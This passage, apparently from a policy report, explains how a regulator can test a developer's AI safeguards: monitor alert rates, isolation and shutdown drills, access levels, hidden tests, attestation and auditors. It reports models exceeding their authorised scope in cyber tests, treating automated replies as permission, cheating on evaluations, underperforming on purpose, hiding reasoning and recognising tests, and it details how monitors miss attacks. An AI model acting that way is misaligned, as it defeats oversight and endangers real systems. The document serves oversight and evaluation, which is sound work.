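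To estimate the yearly risk, the developer averages the chance of success over how long attackers persist, then multiplies it by the number of attempts and the damage from each success. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist if nobody had the model, which gives the risk the model adds.

This approach produces a number that a regulator can compare with a limit. It also shows how quickly a developer has to react. In one simulation, a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards appears suddenly, and the risk takes three months to pass the limit. A developer that can fix the problem or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time.

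Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and the three-month figure depends on the values they chose. They assume the attacker is a novice with less than $30,000, so the result doesn't cover a well-funded group. They also accept that their argument is hard to make where a few requests could cause great harm or the harm could come quickly. This limitation matters for Northmere because a customer could misuse its computer-security functions within hours.

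### Alerts, coverage and response times

For monitoring, the first problem is that harmful sessions are rare. Say customers run a million sessions in a month, and ten of them are harmful. A monitor that detects 99% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will raise these alerts:

- Real cases: 0.99 × 10 ≈ 10
- False alarms: 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alert in 1,000 points to a harmful session. At five minutes each, the alerts would take more than 800 hours to review, and a reviewer who has dismissed 900 false alarms may well dismiss the next alert without reading it. The 99% detection rate would still be accurate, but it would be a poor guide to how many harmful sessions reviewers stopped.

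Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.05% would leave 500 false alarms, which a small team could review properly. Two-stage monitoring is one way to do this. In Anthropic's production system, a check that uses little compute reads all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a second check that uses more. Northmere should also test its reviewers. If the monitor flags 96% of planted commands and reviewers recognise 80% of those, together they catch 77%.

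Gaps in coverage reduce the catch rate further. In March, a tenth of Northmere-4's commands bypassed the monitor. A monitor that catches 96% of the harmful commands it checks would have caught about 86% of all harmful commands if they were spread evenly, and none if they were all among the commands that bypassed it.

A developer can monitor a large number of sessions and still have gaps in its coverage, as OpenAI's disclosures show. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company said it had monitored tens of millions of its internal coding agents' work sessions over five months, and that no real conversation had triggered the highest severity level. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which followed the Hugging Face incident, acknowledges that its monitoring had not covered all the runs in which models used tools. An assessor should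 therefore ask for the share of activity monitored, broken down by team and type of work. OpenAI says monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, so a team short of computing power has a reason to cut it.

A response time depends on when measurement starts. The earlier version of OpenAI's system reviewed a session within 30 minutes of its end. If Northmere-4 issued a harmful command at 2 a.m. in a session that ended at 5 a.m., a review at 5:30 would meet that target but come three and a half hours after the command. OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Northmere should measure the whole interval, from the command to the moment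 someone stops the model.

What a good score on all these measures shows depends on the kind of commands that were planted. If each was harmful by itself, the trial didn't test whether the monitor would detect a harmful plan spread across forty harmless-looking steps.

### Testing whether a research environment is isolated

OpenAI says it designed its new network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service is not enough to gain unauthorised access to the internet or other internal networks. An assessor can try to disprove this claim.

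Northmere could make the same claim about the 14 components of its isolated network. It would give hired testers full control of one component at a time and five days to contact an outside server. The result would be how many components they succeeded from, how long they took, and whether Northmere's staff noticed. Testers should start inside because making them break in first would test two measures at once and might leave the inner barrier untested.

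If nobody gets out from any of the 14, Northmere has good evidence about single failures, but none about the 91 possible pairs of failures. The test also can't cover a connection missing from Northmere's list, or one that an engineer adds the next day. Northmere should therefore repeat the quick parts of the test after every change to the network. OpenAI is investing in using its own models to test its boundaries continuously. This speeds up testing, but a model that behaves differently under test might not report every route it finds.

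The testers' skill also limits what a test result can prove. Five days of work by good specialists shows little about a model that can try thousands of approaches at once.

### RAND's security levels

Security tests need a description of the thief. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues provided one in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organisation RAND that defines five security levels by the attackers each would probably stop:

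- SL1 stops amateurs.
- SL2 stops professional criminals who make opportunistic attempts.
- SL3 stops crime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 stops the standard operations of leading state agencies and similar institutions.
- SL5 stops most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions.

A security level is a judgement about a whole set of defences, so no single test can establish it. If specialists with an engineer's access fail to copy Northmere's weights in 30 days, that supports the part of SL3 that concerns insiders. It doesn't support SL4 or SL5, because Northmere can't hire a state's best hackers and give them years. At those levels, an assessor has to rely mostly on design evidence, such as an inspection of the hardware and of who can enter the building. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) defines SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart"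 state operations of this kind, and that cautious wording suits the limited evidence.

An assessor can also use the RAND report to see how much a security test left out. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. If Northmere's specialists tried nine of them, the assessor should ask what protects the weights from the other 29.

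A regulator still has to decide which level a developer needs, because the levels describe what would stop an attacker but don't establish which attackers to expect. Even securing the weights to SL5 wouldn't protect everything worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that someone can pass on a valuable training method in a brief conversation.

### Shutdown and rollback drills

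The measure of success in a shutdown drill is the time from the order until the last copy stops. Northmere claims it took five minutes in each of six unannounced drills. An observer should time each drill and confirm the result from the servers' records, because a manager who sees the main service stop may not know about a copy still running in a test environment.

Six successes are weak statistical evidence. If the true success rate were 61%, Northmere would still pass six drills in a row about 5% of the time, so the drills rule out only failure rates above about 39%. Shutdowns are easy to practise on copies of the system, and Northmere could run 59 such drills in a few months. The six live drills would then test what practice on a copy can't, such as whether the night staff have the right passwords.

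A rollback is measured by the time until every customer is using the previous version with its safeguards working. Northmere should then send some harmful test requests, in case the old version has come back without its current classifiers. A rollback doesn't undo anything the newer model has already done.

The five minutes cover only the last step, carrying out the order to stop. If Northmere took 30 minutes to raise an alert and 30 more to decide, as OpenAI's limits allow, the model would run for 65 minutes after the monitor detected the problem. At March's average rate, Northmere-4 would issue about 1,750 commands in that time. Some drills should therefore begin with a planted harmful command rather than with the order to stop. Clymer and colleagues also recommend that developers practise responding to emerging risks before releasing a model. No drill can show that the chief executive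 would give the order if stopping the model cost $10 million a day.

### Why several layers can fail together

Northmere can multiply the miss rates of two safeguards only if they fail independently. If they don't, it needs to know how closely their misses are correlated. Suppose Northmere adds a second monitor, and each monitor misses 4% of harmful commands. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that gets past both is

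0.04² + ρ × 0.04 × 0.96

With ρ = 0.3, both monitors miss about 1.3% of commands, compared with 0.16% if their misses were independent.

Northmere can measure how often both monitors miss the same command by running them on the same 500 commands. If their misses were independent, it would expect about one command to get past both, but with a correlation of 0.3 it would expect six or seven. A developer that tests each layer on different commands can't measure this overlap.

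Cunningham and colleagues looked for such overlap between their classifiers. Two were separate AI models that read the conversation, and one was a probe that read the activations of the model they were guarding. The two separate models tended to rank attacks in a similar order, and combining them helped only modestly. The probe's ranking was less like theirs, and combining it with the larger of the two models gave the lowest rate of successful attacks. The researchers chose each classifier's weight using the same attacks they used to score the combinations, which makes every combination look slightly better than it is. For the best combination, though, equal weights did nearly as well.

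Northmere should buy a second monitor that works differently from the first, because two monitors built from the same AI model and trained on the same examples will probably miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through even when a classifier was sound, and one such bug might disable several layers of defense at once. An assessor should therefore insist on testing the complete system as customers use it, as well as its parts.

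### How test results go out of date

A test covers only the attacks that people knew about at the time. Anthropic's earlier classifiers did well in their first tests, but further testing found two kinds of attack that could evade them. New attacks are more likely to be found after release, because many more people look for weaknesses and can share what they find.

As the model becomes more capable, it can also fail in ways its tests don't cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and wrote new evaluations. Northmere should retest whenever it changes the model, the monitor or the tools, and whenever someone publishes an attack that works on a similar system. It also needs a fixed date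 for retesting, in case it misses one of those events.

Attacks aimed at an earlier version of a safeguard are a poor test of the new version. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports good results for an improved system on attacks that people had aimed at its predecessor, but warns that these results may not be fully representative. The same problem would arise if Northmere trained its monitor on the 20 commands it missed and then ran the original 500 again. A score of 100% would show that the monitor had learned those 20 commands, but not whether it would catch new ones. Northmere needs to test it on new commands, ideally written by people who don't build the monitor.

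The seriousness of a failure also changes over time. Anthropic's draft scale for computer-security jailbreaks grades each one by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that let a model find a particular software flaw in 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe, but it would score zero today if every scanner can find that flaw. Northmere should therefore record how serious each miss was and the date of that judgement.

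### What a usable test report contains

Published guidance on test reports is growing. *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemistry and biology. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends using shared benchmarks, reporting false-alarm rates, and giving separate results for each major way a developer offers a model, because the safeguards may differ. Northmere's research network and its customer service would therefore need separate reports.

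An assessor should be able to recalculate the score from the report and understand what would make it invalid. Northmere's report on its monitor might contain these entries:

| Item | Northmere's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim, and the date it set the pass mark | At least 95% of planted harmful commands flagged before they run; 10 December 2026 |
| System tested | Northmere-4.2 with all 31 tools, on the research network |
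| Source of the trials | Staff wrote 500 commands from 50 basic ideas; outside testers wrote 200 from 40 |
| Testers | Six specialists, 400 hours, with a full description of the monitor and no shares in Northmere |
| All results, including abandoned runs | 480 of 500 staff commands and 188 of 200 outside commands; one run abandoned after a server fault, raw results attached |
| False alarms | 0.4% of 20,000 ordinary commands |
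| Misses | A description and severity grade for each of the 32 |
| Differences from normal use | Day staff handled every alert |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or any change to the model, monitor or tools |

The monitor caught 96% of the commands written by Northmere's staff and 94% of those written by outsiders. The combined rate of 95.4% doesn't yet support Northmere's claim, even though it looks like a pass, because the true rate could be as low as about 94%. The uncertainty is larger than that range suggests, since the 700 commands came from only 90 basic ideas. The assessor should tell Northmere that it hasn't yet supported its claim. Northmere can then improve the monitor and test it on new commands, or ask for approval to use the model with fewer tools.

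## Judging the evidence without access to the model's internals

An assessor can recalculate the scores in Northmere's test report, but that doesn't show that the tests took place as described or that customers will get the system Northmere tested. Many regulators will have to settle those questions without seeing the model's internals. How much they can establish depends on what else they can see and do.

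### Five kinds of access

| Access | What a regulator can confirm | What it can refute but not confirm | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | That Northmere made a promise | That staff kept the promise | Whether the measure works |
| Queries to the released system | That a particular harmful request gets through, and how often a chosen set does | That no harmful request gets through | Internal use, security of the weights, and which layer blocked a request |
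| Queries to a version with safeguards off | That the model has a dangerous ability | That it lacks one | How well the safeguards work |
| The safeguards themselves, and the logs | How often each safeguard catches a chosen set of commands | That no activity went unlogged | What the model would do in situations that haven't arisen |
| Watching the developer run tests | That the test took place and gave the stated result | That staff do as well on an ordinary day | Whether customers get the tested system |

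A claim that something is impossible is easier to refute than to confirm. A tester who gets one attack program out of Northmere-4 through a customer account has shown that it can be done, but even ten thousand refusals don't prove that it can't, because the next wording might work. A regulator can measure a rate without seeing any internals, as long as it decides beforehand which commands count. This is a good reason for Northmere to write its sub-claims as rates.

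Query access is more informative when the regulator can try the same requests with safeguards on and off. Suppose the released system refuses all of a regulator's 200 harmful requests, but with the safeguards off, the model gives a useful answer to only 20 of them. Only those 20 refusals are evidence that the safeguards prevent harm, because the model couldn't have helped with the other 180 requests anyway.

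"Safeguards off" can mean that the developer has switched off the separate programs that block requests, in which case the model may still refuse because of its training. It can also mean that the developer has supplied a "helpful-only" model, which was never trained to refuse. A helpful-only model shows what an attacker might get by defeating every defence, but its weights differ from those of the model on sale, so its behaviour is poor evidence of how that model behaves.

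The time allowed for testing also limits the results. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, whereas outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. They say that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. During a longer test, the developer may change the model before release, leaving the testers with results for an old version.

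Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels. AL1 combines queries with minimal information about the model, AL2 adds limited access to internals and substantial information, and AL3 gives full access to both. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL3 for large jumps in capability. (The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose grade something else, the confidence an audit deserves.)

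The three levels are a convenient shorthand, but they don't suit a regulator that can't see the weights. Such a regulator might still inspect every safeguard, log and internal test result, which would give it AL1 access to the model and close to AL3 access to information. Northmere's regulator should therefore negotiate model access and information access separately.

### The argument for looking inside

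Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that queries alone are too weak a basis for judging an AI system. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so testers have to guess which ones matter. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can rule out a failure. Testers also can't study an input filter separately from the model behind it. And a developer that knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

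Access to internals gives testers more to work with:

- Gradients show how a small change in the input would alter the output, so a program can search for inputs that cause a failure instead of guessing.
- Testers can alter the activations directly, which may reveal failures that are hard to trigger with text.
- A little extra training, called fine-tuning, can bring back dangerous abilities that earlier safety training had only suppressed.
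- Testers can look for what the model represents internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If a program can't tell from the model's activations whether a user claimed to be liberal or conservative, that is stronger evidence against this sort of flattery than a set of even-handed answers.

A regulator can have a model's internals examined without taking the weights from the developer. Casper and colleagues describe an interface through which testers run their tools on the model while its parameters stay on the developer's servers. Testers could also develop their methods on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one, or work in a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites. A regulator should ask for one of these arrangements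 before accepting that trade secrecy rules out any access to the internals.

The paper is more convincing about finding faults than about ruling them out. It acknowledges that methods for interpreting activations are imperfect and that nobody has thoroughly analyzed a large model. Even with full access, a regulator could finish its work without knowing whether Northmere-4 is safe.

Later work mostly supports them. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, cite experiments from 2025 in which attacks on a model's internals uncovered dangerous abilities that queries had missed. They also report some improvement in access, such as letting testers see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. But Brundage and colleagues found in 2026 that outsiders can often only query the model and that the developer decides how much access they get.

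*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to queries. It calls query access the minimum for an informative audit, because queries give concrete evidence about the specific system, work on any kind of model and are easy to repeat. It goes too far in claiming that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. A developer might give testers a different version from the one customers use, and a model might behave differently when it recognises a test.

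A better reply to Casper and colleagues is that many control measures aren't part of the model. An inspector can't learn from activations whether a cable connects the test network to the internet, who has a login or how long a shutdown takes. To check these, the inspector needs to enter the building and read the logs. Casper and colleagues would call much of this "outside-the-box" access, and they want auditors to have it as well.

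The reply works for most of Northmere's measures, but some safeguards are partly inside the model, such as the Anthropic probe that reads the activations of the model it guards. A regulator can test the whole system, but it can't test the probe alone unless the developer shares the probe's scores. The regulator also needs evidence about Northmere-4's abilities to know how strong the containment has to be, and some of those abilities may show up only in tests that use internals.

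### Tests the applicant cannot prepare for

A regulator without access to internals can make up for some of what it lacks by controlling the tests. It can choose them itself and reveal them late. For the monitor, this could work as follows:

1. Northmere stops changing the system and sends the regulator a hash of the model, the monitor and their settings.
2. The regulator writes 200 harmful commands and sends Northmere a hash of the list. Neither side can now change anything without the other finding out.
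3. On the day of the test, the regulator reveals the commands and watches Northmere run them.
4. Both sides check the hashes and keep a copy of the raw results.

Northmere should get ten sample commands a month before the test, so that a formatting problem doesn't count as a miss. The regulator needs new commands for each later test, since Northmere could train on the old ones. OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-6 Astra. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test came from an attacking model that had not generated any of Astra's training data. But OpenAI chose all the prompts itself, whereas a regulator would choose them under an approval scheme.

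The regulator can also plant faults in Northmere's daily work and see whether anyone notices. The faults must be harmless even if everyone misses them. One might be a command to copy a file labelled as the weights that actually contains random numbers. Another might be an attempt to contact an outside server that the regulator owns. One Northmere officer, who doesn't handle alerts, should hold a sealed list of the faults in case staff start an expensive emergency response.

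Where the regulator plants faults matters as much as how many it plants. Suppose Northmere has 12 equally large research groups and has switched the monitor off for one of them. If the regulator plants 24 faults in groups picked at random, the chance that none reaches the unmonitored group is (11/12)²⁴, or about 12%. If it instead plants two in every group, both faults in the unmonitored group will go undetected. A working monitor that misses 4% of such faults would miss both only about once in 600 times if the misses were independent, so the regulator would know which group to investigate.

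Faults also have to be spread over time and varied. A test in May won't reveal that a monitor was off in March, and staff will soon learn to recognise a strange command that always arrives at the same time each week.

For a shutdown drill, the regulator picks the hour and gives the order. It can measure the result independently by sending the service a harmless request every second and noting when the replies stop, but someone still has to check the servers for other copies. Northmere may object that stopping a live service is expensive. If all of its $300 million in yearly revenue came from one service, a five-minute shutdown would cost it about $3,000, although the interruption could cost its customers far more.

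Finally, the regulator can repeat a sample of the developer's own tests. Northmere reported that its monitor flagged 480 of 500 commands. Suppose the true number was 450 and someone had changed 30 misses into successes. If the regulator reran 100 of the reported successes, chosen at random, the sample would have more than a 99.9% chance of including at least one of the 30, and the monitor would probably miss that command again. A few different results don't prove fraud, because some AI systems give different answers to the same input. Before the rerun, the regulator should ask Northmere how much its results normally vary.

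Repeating a test is much better at catching false reporting than bad design. If Northmere's 500 commands were too easy, they will be just as easy the second time. The regulator should also read a sample of the full records, because a score alone doesn't show how the model got it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability.

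### What government testers have found

AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, do much of this testing. They have worked with developers under voluntary agreements, so neither has been deciding whether to approve a model.

The work of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how much testers can learn without access to a model's internals. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way past a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Yet every system they tested was still vulnerable, and several hours is not long for a determined attacker. From these tests, they could confirm that safeguards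 had improved and refute any claim that a system was impossible to misuse.

US CAISI and UK AISI have sometimes had much more than query access. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave them early versions of its classifiers, models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, and documents on how the safeguards worked and where they were weak. Testers could also see the classifiers' scores, so they could tell how close a blocked request had come to getting through. They found several vulnerabilities, one of which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards rather than fix only that fault.

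Anthropic concludes that deeper access makes testing more effective. That is plausible, and a company that values secrecy has little reason to make it up. But Anthropic didn't give a second team less access for comparison, so nobody knows how many of the faults a team could have found with ordinary queries alone.

CAISI's work with OpenAI shows why testers need time. In July 2025 it tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf, for security flaws. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities and at first thought attackers couldn't use either. After further analysis, its experts built an attack that worked about half the time. If they had stopped at their first conclusion, they would have reported that the defences had held.

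AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) describes a test of whether the model would attack targets without authorisation. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software that other people rely on. AISI used language models to simulate the whole environment, so nothing Astra did could affect a real system. It also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block such attacks, to see what the model would attempt without them.

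Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally completed the attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. It often asked for permission first and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

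OpenAI's own tests gave a different impression. The system card, published 25 days earlier, describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Both results could be right, since a model can be safer in ordinary coding and more dangerous in a security exercise. But an assessor who had read only the system card would have little reason to expect AISI's result. This is about the best available evidence that regulators should choose some of the tests themselves.

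The 29.2% was measured with the classifiers off, so it does not estimate how often Astra would do this for a customer. If the classifiers stopped 95% of such attacks, for example, about 1.5% of runs would still succeed. Measuring the rate for customers requires the same test with the classifiers on. The comparison between models is more reliable than the rate because all three were given the same kind of test, although they may have differed in how readily they detected the simulation.

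On 1 December, AISI published another result from tests with safeguards off. The tests used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took control of the network in every completed run, while Sol never did. AISI says the results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use.

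Testers also make mistakes. A misconfigured router in Zero Energy gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network also had no human defenders. AISI disclosed both facts. An applicant should have the right to see and challenge such details before a regulator refuses approval based on a test.

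Computing costs are modest for this kind of work. A typical successful run on Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, so 59 runs would cost about $10,000. Skilled staff and the test network probably cost far more, and a regulator would need both for each new kind of risk.

Testing without safeguards can also cause the harm it is meant to measure. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents had taken unauthorised action on the live internet, against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber test. Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from Sol, whose classifiers were off. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Before a regulator asks Northmere for an unprotected model, it should therefore show that its own test environment meets the containment standard it sets for Northmere.

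### Proving that customers get the tested model

Every result so far applies only to the system the testers examined. Northmere could give the regulator a careful version and sell a cheaper or less restricted one, by mistake or on purpose.

The simplest check is to buy access as an ordinary customer and repeat part of the test. If the released system answers requests that the tested one refused, something has changed. Matching answers are weaker evidence that the two systems are the same, because two versions can agree on a few hundred requests and differ on others. This check also doesn't work for a model that only Northmere's staff use.

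A cryptographic commitment is stronger. Northmere calculates a hash of the model and files it with the regulator. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights. The commitment should also cover the monitor, its alert threshold, the model's standing instructions and the list of tools, because changing any of these could make the system less safe even if the weights stay the same.

But the hash only identifies a file, not which file Northmere's servers are running. Someone trustworthy has to check that, and a machine can do this in two ways.

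Secure hardware is the more practical of the two. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the computer's owner can't normally read or change. The processor hashes the program and model loaded there, then uses a secret key built in by its manufacturer to sign a statement of what it ran. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests this way. The developer supplies the model and the auditor supplies the test. Neither sees the other's material, and both get a signed result. When customers use the model later, the same hardware could sign a statement that it is running the version with the approved hash.

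The regulator then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of Northmere. *Attestable Audits* acknowledges that dependence, and researchers have found practical attacks on such hardware. Charnock and colleagues add that these protected areas, also called secure enclaves, still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. They think privacy-preserving tools in general must become more efficient and less burdensome before developers can rely on them at scale.

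The other way uses a mathematical method, the zero-knowledge proof, instead of special hardware. Such a proof shows that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers used in it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies a compact type of these proofs to AI testing. The developer commits to a fixed set of private weights, runs the model on public test questions and produces a proof that those weights gave those answers. Anyone can then check the claimed score without seeing the weights or running the test again.

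A developer could train on public questions, so the regulator can make Northmere commit to its weights first and only then publish the questions.

South and colleagues say the method works on any standard neural network, though the computing it needs varies. Proving a calculation takes far more computing than doing it, and the models they demonstrated it on may not be comparable in size to Northmere-4. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 times as much computing as the work it covers. Proving that the monitor's results on 500 commands were genuine would then take as much computing as checking 500,000 ordinary commands, which is about two weeks of the monitor's work at March's rate. Northmere could do that once a year. Proving every result in daily use would take 1,000 times the monitor's current computing power, which no company would pay for.

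For now, a sensible regulator would use commitments everywhere, since they require almost no computation, and use secure hardware for the most important tests. It could reserve zero-knowledge proofs for small programs, such as a simple classifier.

All these methods prove what ran, but not whether the test was any good. If Northmere's 500 commands were too easy, the regulator would have unforgeable proof only that the monitor had passed an easy test. A proof about one model also can't show that Northmere isn't running another model elsewhere.

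### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it has detected a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that the share of test cases in which a model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

Those figures count only what the model wrote down, and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI's system card for Astra has the same limitation, because it tracks reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model only when that reasoning appears in the chain of thought. The card also reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform deliberately in evaluations, it could do so undetected. OpenAI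 stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so they show that Astra can do this but not that it tends to do so without instruction.

How much this weakens good test results depends on how often the model recognises a test. Suppose Northmere-4 would exceed its permissions in 5% of real tasks of a certain kind, but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *q* of tests, testers will see it exceed its permissions in 5% × (1 − *q*) of them.

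| Share of tests recognised | Misbehaviour testers see | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 59 |
| 20.6% | 4% | 74 |
| 95% | 0.25% | About 1,200 |
| All | None | No number is enough |

A regulator can overcome a recognition rate of 20.6% by running more tests, but if the rate is near 100%, a perfect test record is almost no evidence of how the model behaves in real use. The regulator doesn't know the actual rate, and the model's written reasoning gives only a minimum for it.

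A model that recognizes a simulation could also behave worse, since it might attack a target because nobody can get hurt. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its September result, so the 29.2% could be too high or too low. AISI still considers it possible that Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation, given its review of the transcripts and earlier incidents in which models attacked real targets.

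Better simulations help, but they are hard to build. In April 2026 AISI put an AI agent inside a closed test environment and took steps to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, identified one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Northmere's regulator could base its tests on real tasks from the company's logs, as OpenAI did with its coding tasks. It could also compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. If the monitor flags 1 in 10,000 commands in tests and 8 in 10,000 commands of the same kind in ordinary use, the tests are missing some of the behaviour that the monitor flags in ordinary use.

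OpenAI revised its system card six days after publication to say that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in every setting. For the same reason, an approval file should depend as little as possible on the model having behaved well. A locked door works the same way whether or not Northmere-4 knows that someone is testing the lock. Hired specialists can attack the network, the regulator can plant harmful commands without asking the model to write them, and staff can practise shutting the service down. These tests don't depend on the model's cooperation, although they may still underestimate what a more capable model could do against the same measures.

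### The least access that settles each claim

Northmere's regulator can settle most of the sub-claims without the weights, provided it can visit the company, read the logs and choose the tests.

| Northmere's claim | Least access that can settle it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 120 named engineers send requests to the model | Login records and the servers' own request logs | Whether anyone shares a login |
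| The monitor flags at least 95% of planted harmful commands before they run | The monitor and its raw results, with commands the regulator chose and revealed late | Whether the model would issue subtler commands |
| No data leaves or enters the isolated network during the riskiest tests | A visit during the tests, an inspection of every connection and the network records | Whether a more capable model would find another route |
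| Hired specialists fail to copy the weights in 30 days | Watching parts of the attempt, with the specialists' original report and the access logs | Whether a foreign state would succeed |
| Staff stop every running copy within five minutes in each of six drills | Unannounced drills that the regulator orders and times, with the servers' records | Whether managers would give the order in a real emergency |
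| No more than two of 200 applicants with false identities get the strongest computer-security functions | Ordinary customer applications, which the regulator can make itself | Whether criminals have better forgeries |
| Customers get the model that the regulator tested | A commitment to the whole system, plus secure hardware or an inspector who checks what the servers run | Whether the chip maker or inspector is reliable |
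| Together, the measures keep the risk of a catastrophe acceptably low | No level of access settles this, including full access to internals | How the model would behave in situations nobody has tested |

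## Independent auditors and how far their findings can be relied on

Northmere's regulator may not have enough staff to visit the company, read its logs and run tests. It could instead rely on private auditors who work inside the company for months and see confidential material that the regulator never sees. It would then have to judge the auditors as well as Northmere.

The main argument for private auditors is expertise. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, expects licensed auditing to attract former engineers from AI companies, insurance veterans and experts from government AI institutes. Private organisations can also change their methods faster than an agency can change its rules.

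However, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a different proposal, counts only roughly five frontier labs and suggests that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. This is a strong objection to private auditing where a government is willing to pay for specialists. A regulator without specialists may have to rely on an auditor's report or go without an inspection.

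Before relying on a report, the regulator should find out who owns and pays the auditor, whether its staff were able to do the work, what Northmere let them see, and whether they did what the report describes. It can check whether they did the work by repeating some of it. If the auditor says it examined 299 grants of access to the weights, the regulator can look at the same records for 20 of them.

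### Compliance audits and adequacy assessments

A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework, so Northmere could pass one even if it lowered its monitor's required score just before a release. An adequacy assessment judges whether the framework and the measures under it are good enough for the risk. The assessor would ask whether a monitor that misses 7% of planted commands is acceptable for a model that can install software.

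Under the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act, the auditor for the yearly compliance audit needs no licence but must have demonstrated competence. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer has to provide the records, staff and systems that the auditor reasonably needs, though it can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on site.

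The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with its framework, describes any material deviations, and assesses internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real power. An auditor who found that a Northmere team had connected a tool too early might still conclude that the company substantially complied, so a regulator should read the list of deviations before the overall conclusion.

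Very large developers would need both this audit and a continuing adequacy assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a Canary Institute essay, estimates that this top tier contains about five companies. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have required all large developers to hire an IVO, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

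### How an IVO assessment would work

Northmere is too small to need an IVO under the bill, but suppose its own regulator adopted the same procedure:

1. Licence. The IVO gives the government a plan that sets out its methods, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors, and how it will recommend and check repairs. It must also show that it is independent of the AI industry.
2. Access. Northmere gives the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It can impose narrow security rules, but the IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report.
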